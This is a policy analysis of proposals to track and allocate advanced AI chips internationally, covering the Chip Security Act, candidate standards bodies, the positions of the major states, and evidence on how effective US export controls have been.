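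The committee's text would give Commerce up to a year after the bill became law to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Either a timed reply or regular audits would satisfy the requirement. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text asks for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits. This is a fair criticism, since an expected visit is much less likely to reveal anything. Commerce could require surprise visits when it writes the detailed rules.

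Eastland's unnamed sources say the Act is to go into the annual defence bill along with the MATCH Act. Congress had not passed the defence bill by early December 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, link the push for stricter controls to a scandal over contacts between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The Chinese government has dismissed the spying allegations.

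The chip industry's main public objection has been technical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, heard from Nvidia staff that tracking is feasible. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the industry's claim hard to defend for location tracking, but it doesn't show whether meters or licences are feasible.

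Nvidia has a better argument about security. In August 2025 its security chief wrote that hackers could exploit a backdoor (a secret way into a chip) or a switch to turn the chip off remotely. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia denied that there were any. The regulator had pointed to American proposals for tracking chips, so the proposals had already made Chinese buyers more suspicious.

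A location check doesn't need an off-switch, and it reveals much less than a log of a customer's computations, which could expose trade secrets or personal data. But a buyer can't easily confirm that location checking is the only such function, particularly if the maker can update the chip's software later.

Sovereignty is the hardest objection to answer. If the United States could disable chips in Brazil or India, it could threaten their hospitals and banks in an unrelated dispute. Ansari expects importing countries to resist such controls however well the engineering works, and notes that nuclear inspectors have no authority to shut down a reactor. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would reduce the danger, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail.

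### What a standards body could add

An open standard could answer some of these objections, because buyers could read exactly what the tracking function is supposed to do and hire a laboratory to test it. Four kinds of standard would be useful:

- A common identifier, so that a chip keeps one number across borders and owners.
- A format for attestation, so that one program can check records from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips.
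- An audit procedure that fixes the sample size, the documents required and what counts as a missing chip.
- Test methods for measuring how accurately a timed reply locates a chip, or whether a seal shows tampering.

Every mobile phone already has a standard 15-digit identifier, which network operators in many countries use to refuse service to phones reported stolen. The ITU has published frameworks that use these identifiers to deal with counterfeit and stolen devices. AI chips would be harder to police this way, because a data centre can run them without connecting them to a public network.

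Ansari wants countries to start work now on standards for a chip register and on hardware security specifications, before the more ambitious mechanisms are ready. This seems sensible because a common identifier for chips would be useful even if governments never agreed on who should get them.

### The ITU, ISO, IEC and industry groups

The ITU has relevant expertise beyond telephones. Its X.509 standard defines the format of the digital certificates that secure most websites, and chipmakers use the same format for attestation. It also sets standards for measuring network delay, one of which allows 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre, equivalent to the speed used in the calculation above. It has much less experience with the internal workings of processors.

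The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are better suited to audits and testing. They publish the standards governments use to accredit laboratories and inspectors, as well as standards for testing secure hardware. Industry consortia know the most about chips. For example, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks the chip's software.

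| | ITU | ISO and IEC | Industry consortia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expertise** | Networks, digital certificates | Testing, audits, electronics | Chip design, attestation |
| **Members** | 194 states; companies can join | National standards bodies | Mostly companies |
| **Speed** | About two months to approve a finished technical draft, longer if it affects regulation | Usually about three years in all | Varies, often fastest |
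| **Patents** | Free or reasonable licence terms | Same policy as the ITU | Varies; some require free licences |

The ITU's quick procedure for approving standards probably wouldn't apply to chip tracking. For standards that affect regulation, the ITU consults governments for months, and an objection from one delegation at the final meeting can prevent approval. The United States or China could therefore block a standard it disliked. ISO and IEC don't give a single country this power, but their national bodies can take years to agree.

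Patents are unlikely to decide the choice of body, because the ITU, ISO and IEC have had a common patent policy since 2007. If a company holds a patent that a standard requires, it must offer licences free or on reasonable terms, or the body has to leave the patented technology out. Buyers in poorer countries might notice that the ITU lets anyone download its standards free, whereas ISO and IEC usually charge for theirs.

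Membership matters more, because it determines who can influence the standard. TSMC can work on a standard in an industry group, but Taiwan has no seat in the ITU, ISO or IEC. A ministry in Kenya or Indonesia, however, has a voice in the ITU that it would rarely have in a consortium of chip companies.

These bodies can also build on one another's work. An industry group wrote the specification for the Trusted Platform Module, a security component found in most modern PCs, and ISO and IEC adopted it as an international standard in 2009. A similar route would probably be the quickest for chip tracking. Companies could draft the attestation format, and ISO and IEC could turn it into a formal standard and add audit rules. The ITU could contribute the rules for timing signals and help governments with few engineers use the results.

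### One standard or several

Suppose a Malaysian data centre has chips from Nvidia and Huawei, and the United States and China each require their own tracking system. The owner would have to run two sets of software, keep two sets of records and admit two teams of auditors. If the EU adds a third system, Nvidia may have to make another version of its chips for Europe. With one standard, Nvidia could use the same design everywhere and the owner could show one audit report to every supplier.

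Another risk of a shared standard is that a single flaw might make every maker's chips vulnerable, and Ansari notes that some security functions can be replaced only by replacing the hardware. Several independent designs that follow one message format would reduce this risk while keeping most of the savings.

States also have good reason to be wary of security standards that a rival helped to write. In the mid-2000s, American and international standards included a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had promoted. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret key for predicting its output. After leaked documents in 2013 strengthened suspicions of the NSA, the American standards agency withdrew the generator. ISO delegates, including some from American allies, later refused to adopt two NSA ciphers for a standard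 on small devices.

Western governments have been just as wary of Chinese proposals. In 2019, Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed a redesigned internet protocol, called New IP, to the ITU. Critics feared it would make state control of the internet easier, and the ITU did not adopt it.

Publishing a chip standard openly and testing it in several countries would make a hidden weakness easier to find. China could check the specification in its own laboratories and require Chinese designs to use Chinese keys. But it would still have to decide whether to trust the servers that time the replies and the people who can read the register, because a technical standard doesn't determine who runs the servers or who has access to the register.

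## Getting states with opposed interests to agree

Governments would have to agree on who runs a tracking system and who gets chips under it, but they want incompatible things. American leaders want to keep their lead over China, and Chinese leaders want to stop depending on American permission. Most other governments want a supply of chips that neither power can cut off.

### The United States

On 19 November 2026 President Trump told leaders of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had also rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies when he spoke to the UN Security Council in September 2025.

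The same administration backed Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, for her second term as head of the ITU. These positions conflict less than they seem to. Her predecessor, Houlin Zhao, was Chinese, and American companies need the ITU for radio spectrum and satellite orbits. An American secretary-general is useful to Washington while the agency sticks to that work, and she cannot commit the United States to anything on chips.

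Trump seems to fear giving away an advantage more than anything else. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September, he claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead of China in AI and added, "I'm not looking to open it up" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

Trump does not insist on a complete embargo, though. On 20 November he said he wanted only "older chips" to go to China, and that he could accept a total ban but China would then make its own chips, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also suggested to Fox News that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. This would work roughly like a threshold indexed to the best chip on the market, except that Trump can change his mind. His cabinet is also divided. Commerce Secretary Howard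 Lutnick has favoured sales to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is more hawkish.

An agreement might appeal to Washington if it constrained China in ways American officials could verify and left American licensing alone. A serious accident might do more to change Washington's position. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi while under pressure over technology outages at home, which had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

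### China

The evidence that China wants more American chips is mixed. Four months after the January 2026 rule opened the way to H200 sales, Nvidia had not delivered one to any of the ten approved Chinese buyers (Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026)). In November, Bessent said Chinese firms were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build up their own chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent has an interest in playing down the sales, but his explanation is consistent with the lack of deliveries. A promise of second-best American chips would probably not be enough to bring China into a treaty.

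Chipmaking tools matter more to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit, quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, expects the MATCH Act to be "a pretty big red line". China also has a chokepoint in rare earths, metals that many electronics factories need. When the United States extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in September 2025, China answered the next month with sweeping rare earth controls. Both governments then shelved their measures.

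Chinese leaders publicly object to the principle behind the controls. In July 2026 Xi argued against stretching the idea of national security in AI and against putting one country's security above others' (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026)). His foreign ministry made the same case against Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains, when it complained about "closed, exclusive groupings". China would presumably want an equal part in writing the rules and a guarantee that its factories could keep their foreign machines running.

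### China's own organisation for AI

China has meanwhile founded an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. That autumn, Xi told APEC leaders that WAICO could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community" (Newsmax, *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade*, 2025).

Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where the organization will have its headquarters. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, and Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) also lists Brazil as a founder. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). No G7 or EU member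 was among the first 29, according to The Business Times' *Waico*.

By November there were 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). China's legislature was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, and Russia's government accepted it later that month. It is unclear whether the treaty is in force yet. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (Клерк.ру, 2026) gives 26 November as both the date the treaty takes effect and the date of the Russian decree, so Клерк.ру may have confused the two.

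WAICO's stated aims include wider access to AI technologies and services (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)). That could cover hardware, but the published aims include no chip quota, export rule or inspections. So far China has mainly offered training, including 5,000 places for people from developing countries. Huawei showed a large AI computing system at the conference after the signing, but it would struggle to supply many foreign customers while it can't make enough chips for China.

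China has invited its rivals to join WAICO. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States before the Shenzhen summit (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*), and Beijing has also approached the European Commission, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*. Neither is known to have accepted. At least one government, Kazakhstan's, sees no need to choose between WAICO and Pax Silica and belongs to both.

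### Rivalry inside the ITU

China is also strong in the committees that write technical standards. In 2025 the ITU adopted a standard for testing large AI models, and a Chinese state-backed institute is now leading the effort to put it into use (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on AI in robots and other machines. Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs the ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while his Chinese colleagues "have organized themselves".

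If the ITU wrote a standard for tracking chips, Chinese engineers would probably draft much of it. Western companies could send more engineers, but the United States would have to care enough about the result to encourage them to.

A dispute over a conference venue gives some idea of how China and the United States behave inside the ITU. When the agency's 48-member Council met in June 2025, China offered to host the 2027 radio conference in Shanghai and to help pay for the least developed countries to attend. The United States proposed an American city or Geneva instead. The Council voted for Shanghai, and the United States, Italy and Canada challenged the decision, Access Partnership (2025) reports. The ITU's calendar now lists the conference as opening in Shanghai in October 2027.

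A host can't change the Radio Regulations, so the practical stakes were modest, but the two governments still forced a vote. China won with an offer that cost little and met a need, since many poor countries can't afford to send engineers abroad for four weeks. It could make larger offers of the same kind in a vote on chips, and the United States would have good reason to think it might lose again. This is probably the main obstacle to an ITU role in allocating chips, because Washington would be handing a decision about American products to a body in which it has one vote in 194.

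### Taiwan's missing seat

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but can't vote in the ITU. In 1971 the UN General Assembly recognised the government in Beijing as the only lawful representative of China, and the UN's agencies did the same. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and opposes anything that treats it as a state.

An ITU chip treaty could thus impose duties on factories in Taiwan without the consent of the government that regulates them. Beijing might claim the right to consent on Taiwan's behalf, but Taipei would reject that claim. Taiwanese officials also see the factories as part of the island's security, because the factories give other countries a reason to protect it. When Lutnick suggested in 2025 that half of the chips America needs should be made in America, Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said her government would not agree to such a split.

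Taiwan has no seat in the ITU, but inspectors could still work there if Beijing tolerated it. The IAEA has inspected nuclear sites in Taiwan for more than fifty years under an agreement that includes the United States, and it describes its relations with the island as non-governmental. Taiwan has no vote in the IAEA, however, and would be very unlikely to accept the same terms for the chip industry it depends on.

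Taiwan has belonged to the body that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific since 2004. It joined as a "fishing entity" under the name Chinese Taipei, alongside China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU. Every government that a chip agreement needs is represented there, and they have agreed on catch limits and on boarding one another's ships. A chip treaty could similarly admit Taiwan as a "producing entity". China accepted the arrangement for fishing because a Taiwanese fleet outside the rules would have damaged everyone's catch. It might see less reason to accept it for chips, particularly in an agreement meant to restrict its own supply.

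### The other producers and the EU

Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands have more in common with one another than with Washington, because each sells a great deal to China and fears losing that business through a decision it did not make. Yasutoshi Nishimura, Japan's industry minister in 2023, presented his government's controls on chipmaking tools as the duty of a technological nation and denied that they targeted any one country. Japanese firms also need Chinese rare earths, so an openly anti-Chinese agreement would be expensive for them.

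South Korea's difficulty is that Samsung and SK hynix make a large share of their ordinary memory chips in China. In August 2025 the United States withdrew the standing permission that let them bring American tools into those factories, and later replaced it with yearly approvals. South Korea's trade ministry said it had stressed to Washington how much the world's chip supply depended on keeping the factories running. South Korea would gain a lot from a treaty that fixed such permissions for five or ten years.

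The Dutch government told parliament in a 2023 letter that it wanted to keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term strategic dependence and preserve Dutch technological leadership. Its objection to the MATCH Act is mostly about who sets the rules. It might accept a strict common rule if it had a vote on changes and the United States promised not to apply American law to ASML.

The rest of the EU mainly buys AI chips. After the AI Diffusion Rule put most of its members in the capped tier, two European commissioners said the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". In a joint statement with the United States that August, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements similar to American ones. So it has offered to tighten its own controls in return for chips, and would probably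 accept the same terms from an international body that treated all 27 members alike. But the EU wants the ITU to keep to its present mandate, so it would have to choose a different body or change its position.

### Countries that mostly buy

The Gulf states have money and electricity, and have done well by bargaining one-on-one with Washington. In November 2025 the United States authorised two state-backed firms, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting conditions. The Emirates had earlier promised to align its security rules with American ones. By July 2026 the United States had relaxed its curbs on the Emirates after the country's support in the conflict with Iran, according to a headline beside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation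 Organization* (2026).

A quota by population would give these countries far fewer chips than they can get now, so they would resist it. But the United States grants their current access at its own discretion and can withdraw it. At the 20 November briefing, Trump said that the United States would not let its companies build data centres abroad. He gave few details, and a ban would contradict much of his policy in the Gulf, but after hearing this a rich buyer might see more value in a contract with several suppliers than before.

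India wants computing power without accepting a lower rank in a system that other states control. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that governance also meant access for all, and listed computing power among the things the Global South lacks most. India has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, but it signed the San Francisco Declaration. A scheme with one standard for every member would suit India, as long as Indian officials helped to set the standard.

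Countries with few chips want affordable computing power. In April 2025, African governments called for a $60 billion fund to pay for AI infrastructure, skills and companies. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that such countries form "compute coalitions" to pool hardware and expertise, and cites an African project that would sell AI services in local currencies. A coalition could help a university in Ghana sooner than a treaty would, but it would still depend on a supplier for its processors.

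These countries have many votes in the UN but little to withhold from the chip producers, so they need rivals to compete for their support, as WAICO and Pax Silica now do. The new American rule specifically requires licences for five countries, including Indonesia and Brazil, both founders of WAICO. China could present itself as the less demanding supplier if it had chips to spare.

### What the UN process covers

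The UN has started three processes on AI, and none deals with who may buy chips. The 40-member scientific panel assesses evidence on AI's effects. Its preliminary report covers problems such as AI-generated child abuse images, the lack of good tests for autonomous AI agents, and the environmental impact of infrastructure. It also identifies more than 40 types of governance instrument worldwide and finds that most governance is voluntary.

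The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives so that, for example, a report of an AI accident in one country could be understood in another. Costa Rica suggested agreeing on a minimum set of common terms and methods by 2027. Chatham House considers the concentration of chips in a few countries part of the problem that led to the meeting, but concludes that the Dialogue can't bind the United States or China or compete with Pax Silica and WAICO.

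A few days later, Bogdan-Martin launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. Its more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and China's ZTE. Its job is to widen access and build trust, and it has no power to regulate. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is represented, so the commission includes Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, without the government that licenses its exports.

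The commission could still persuade a company to donate computing time or sell it cheaply. It is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010 to get more people online. Stokel-Walker notes that a quarter of the world's population is still offline 15 years later, though that is hardly all the fault of a commission without money or legal power.

Two senior UN officials doubt that states can reach global agreement. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, called agreement among its 193 members "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, thinks binding global frameworks for AI are essentially unachievable in the present political climate.

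### The US-China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. The May summit in Beijing produced no signed document on AI. In Washington in September, the two governments created a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word, except that the American text refers to the technology as "super intelligence".

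Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, also discussed an emergency procedure for serious incidents. Reuters sources cited by VOA said it was not yet operating in mid-November. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that the two sides would use the talks there to work out these warnings and share ways of testing advanced AI.

Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access to chips. China's commerce ministry was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures, but the rule took effect on the day of the meeting.

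The summit produced no known agreement on chips. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that China's account left out chip controls, rare earths and the Nvidia scandal, though it promised more cooperation on AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the agreement Bessent described would extend that promise to other military operations. Neither government has explained how the other could check that it is complying. The "joint guardrails" that Trump announced the next day came with no text or timetable.

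The incident channel would be the most useful result if it works, because officials who regularly exchange warnings may later be able to discuss inspections. But Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research thinks the Nvidia scandal has probably reduced the chance of talks on AI safety. She told CNA that China sees a fight inside the American government and doesn't know whom it can talk to. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

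### A negotiation open to every state

A universal negotiation would give importing countries the most influence, and its result would be the hardest to dismiss as a cartel. But the importers' influence also makes this kind of negotiation the least likely to attract the producers. The United States would have to drop its opposition to international rules on AI, Taiwan would need some form of representation, and importers would have to accept that some of them might not qualify for chips.

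States are more likely to agree if the text requires less of them. Almost every government could probably accept a common format for reporting AI accidents or the size of large data centres, and the Global Dialogue is already discussing shared terms and incident reports. Each added provision that affects who gets chips would lose the support of some producers. A universal agreement therefore seems realistic on measurement and perhaps on training and aid, but unlikely on allocation until the producers have agreed among themselves.

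### A US-China deal that others join

The Non-Proliferation Treaty began as a deal between rivals. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, and other governments then bargained for promises of peaceful nuclear technology and eventual disarmament. Most countries later joined, though France and China waited until 1992.

Washington and Beijing have no shared aim on chips comparable to the wish for fewer nuclear powers that Washington and Moscow had in common. Each also seems to think its position will improve if it waits. Trump believes America is well ahead, and Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese political scientist, thinks Xi's aim at the summits was to stall by keeping the talks going.

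A small example shows why that prevents a deal. Suppose the two governments are dividing future advantages from AI worth 10 in total. The United States expects to end up with 7 if it makes no deal, and China expects 5. To satisfy both, an agreement would have to provide at least:

7 + 5 = 12

Suppose the United States and China have a total of 10 to divide, and without a deal the United States expects to get 7 and China expects 5. No agreement can satisfy both, because their expectations add up to 12. If bad news lowered those expectations to 5 and 4, an agreement could give each side what it expects and leave 1 to share. A deal also becomes possible if both come to believe that an uncontrolled race could destroy part of the total. If each expects to lose 3 that way, the United States expects 4 without a deal and China expects 2, so an agreement that prevented the loss would leave 4 to share.

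An accident that frightened both governments could change their expectations in this way. The governments would also need a working channel between officials and a method of inspection that neither regards as spying. Trump also could not promise that the next Congress would leave a bargain unchanged, because Democrats won both chambers in November and members of both parties want tighter controls on China.

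Other producers might refuse a deal they had no part in. China could ask for concessions over Taiwan in return, and Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan again in Shenzhen. The United States and China would then be negotiating over Taiwan's main industry and its security without Taiwan present. A more modest deal, in which the two governments declared their largest data centres and left out sales, would avoid much of this trouble.

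### A producers' group that widens

The Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier group for missiles and their parts, started in 1987 with the G7 countries and now has 35 members, including India. A chip group could grow the same way from Pax Silica. It would need far fewer governments at the start than a universal negotiation, and most of those governments already control exports of chips or chipmaking tools.

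To get that far, Washington would have to settle its dispute with the Dutch, probably by giving the other producers a say over later changes to the controls, including any decision to relax them. The group would need an agreed list and a way to include Taiwan, which could adopt the same controls under its own law even if it never signed. Importing countries would accept inspections only if the producers promised that compliant buyers could get chips. Trump's threat to stop American companies from building abroad makes that promise harder to believe.

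This route is difficult, but it depends mainly on governments that already cooperate, so it is the most likely of the three, at least for the next few years. Its main weakness is that China would remain outside, making its own chips and offering WAICO's members an alternative.

The missile group offers a partial answer too. In 2000 China promised not to help other countries build missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and the United States agreed to waive some sanctions in return. China applied to join the group in 2004, but the members did not admit it. A chip group could offer a similar exchange, in which China reported its large data centres and chip exports, and the producers guaranteed servicing for some of the machines in China's chip factories. China would get servicing it needs without joining a club it has denounced, and the producers could stop the servicing if the reports proved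 false.

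## Weighing the risk reduced against the progress lost

An agreement that every chip-producing state would sign might still do more harm than good if it held back useful work more than it reduced danger. No multilateral regime for AI chips exists, so the nearest evidence comes from the controls that the United States and a few allies have applied since October 2022. That evidence only partly applies, because the United States designed those controls to hold back one country, whereas an international regime would also have to supply the buyers that followed its rules. Nobody can observe how China would have done with all the Nvidia chips it wanted, which also limits the evidence.

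### China's shortage of computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including chips they rent abroad. That is roughly an eighth of the world's total. A colleague who estimated demand instead of counting chips got 2.8 million before seeing the first figure, though ChinaTalk says this method involved a lot of guessing.

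A good part of this supply got round the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts rented foreign computing at nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips at a fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. (Other estimates of both shares run to about a third.) On the institute's figures, closing both routes would leave China with a little over half of what it has:

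100% − 25% − 20% = 55%

China can't easily make up the difference at home. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so in H100-equivalents the comparison is 880,000 to 23 million, or less than 4%. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck:

| Huawei AI chips in 2026 | Source of their memory |
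|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier |
| 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use these up in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, through 2028.

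Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is slower at arithmetic than the one it replaces, though one version has faster memory. This is perhaps the clearest sign that the controls have had an effect. The 950 is about half as fast as the H100, while the 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, was about three quarters as fast. Epoch AI thinks this is probably because TSMC made many of the 910C's processors. Huawei has to get most of the 950's from SMIC, and probably made them smaller because large ones too often come out defective.

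Supporters of the controls have produced similar estimates. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, and still put its output at 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites an estimate of 1% to 2% of American output. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, thinks SMIC could make far more processors, tens of millions a year, if it gave Huawei all its advanced production lines. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's figures, because each processor also needs memory.

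### The gap between models

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. It is unclear how much of that gap the export controls caused, because the data start after the controls began in October 2022 and there is no earlier gap to compare. The gap also reflects American companies' larger budgets and Chinese companies' ability to learn from American models already on sale.

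The size of the gap depends heavily on who chooses the tests. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. The model looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek conceded a gap of three to six months in its own technical paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes.

CAISI has a national interest in the result, but it set its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have seen. On a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On an unpublished programming test, they scored 44% and 78%. The longer estimate therefore seems closer to the truth. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7%, but a gap in scores can look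 small when both models are near the top of the scale.

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad should eventually be a better test, because it removed a large source of computing power on a known date. So far the evidence is mostly forecasts by unnamed insiders. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.ai, another developer, missed its November target for a new flagship model, and the rule might push the release into 2027.

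However, the rule had been in force for only about a week when that report appeared, so it can't explain much of Z.ai's delay up to then. Another cause was that American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that these defences would affect the next few updates, while the loss of computing power would mainly affect the large training runs behind flagship models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* suggests the gap could grow to nine months. Anyone who later compares the figures will have to separate the effect of the rule from that of the defences against distillation.

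A delay reduces risk only if somebody uses the time. For example, governments might repair vulnerable software before a hostile group gets a model that can exploit it. Some evidence suggests that the lag extends to cyber capabilities. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found Moonshot's model well below the latest frontier models. But none of these studies measures attacks prevented or weapons delayed, and much military software can run on old chips.

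### Whether better software defeats the controls

Some critics think chip controls focus on the wrong thing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, and that small models are becoming more useful. It cites DeepSeek, which released a highly competitive model despite limited hardware. Controls may even have encouraged this work. Chan told a congressional committee that China's focus on efficiency comes partly from its limited access to computing power.

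Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are another way around a hardware rule. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by only four months, according to Epoch AI. They could also be run at lower cost, as Gomes (2026) reports in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

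Defenders of hardware controls can reply that the leader benefits from better software too. Suppose one country has 100,000 chips and its rival has 10,000, and someone publishes a method that halves the computing needed to train any model. A model that once took all of the rival's chips for three months now takes half of them. But the leader can also do twice as much as before and still has ten times the rival's capacity.

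Efficiency gains defeat a rule meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach, but they barely weaken a rule meant to preserve a lead unless the rival keeps its better methods secret.

A barred buyer can download an open model and run it on a few chips, but this doesn't enable it to train the next one. Gomes makes this point too, noting that the steepest falls in cost have been for running trained models. Serving millions of customers still takes many chips, and Chinese companies are short of them. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that DeepSeek and others wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips.

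Recent events mostly support the reply. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Moonshot expects longer delays, which suggests that clever software cannot replace the chips it rents. Even *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes a Chinese analyst who thinks the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for quite some time. He expects China to compete on cheap, practical AI instead.

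That could change in 2027. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips (Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*). If it succeeds, software and networking will have made up for more of the hardware gap than Epoch AI's figures suggest.

Renting foreign computing was the most effective way around the controls while it lasted. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected the amount available to Chinese companies to grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, slightly more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing China had. A rule that covered only hardware deliveries would soon have controlled less than half of the supply.

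### What controls cost the sellers

The best-known estimate of the cost of export controls comes from the Cold War. In 1987 a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, published *Balancing the National Interest*. Using a survey of American companies, it estimated that controls had cost the US economy $9.3 billion and reduced employment by 188,000 jobs in 1985. About $0.5 billion of the financial cost was reduced research spending.

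Only about $1.4 billion of the loss was in sales to the Soviet bloc. Companies lost $5.9 billion, or 63% of the total, in sales to other non-communist countries, because foreign customers could often buy from a European or Japanese supplier without waiting for an American licence. The companies estimated their own losses and had good reason to want looser rules, so the total may be too high, but the pattern is more believable than the exact figures. Allies already coordinated their embargoes through CoCom, but a common list did not prevent this kind of loss while each government still licensed exports in its own way.

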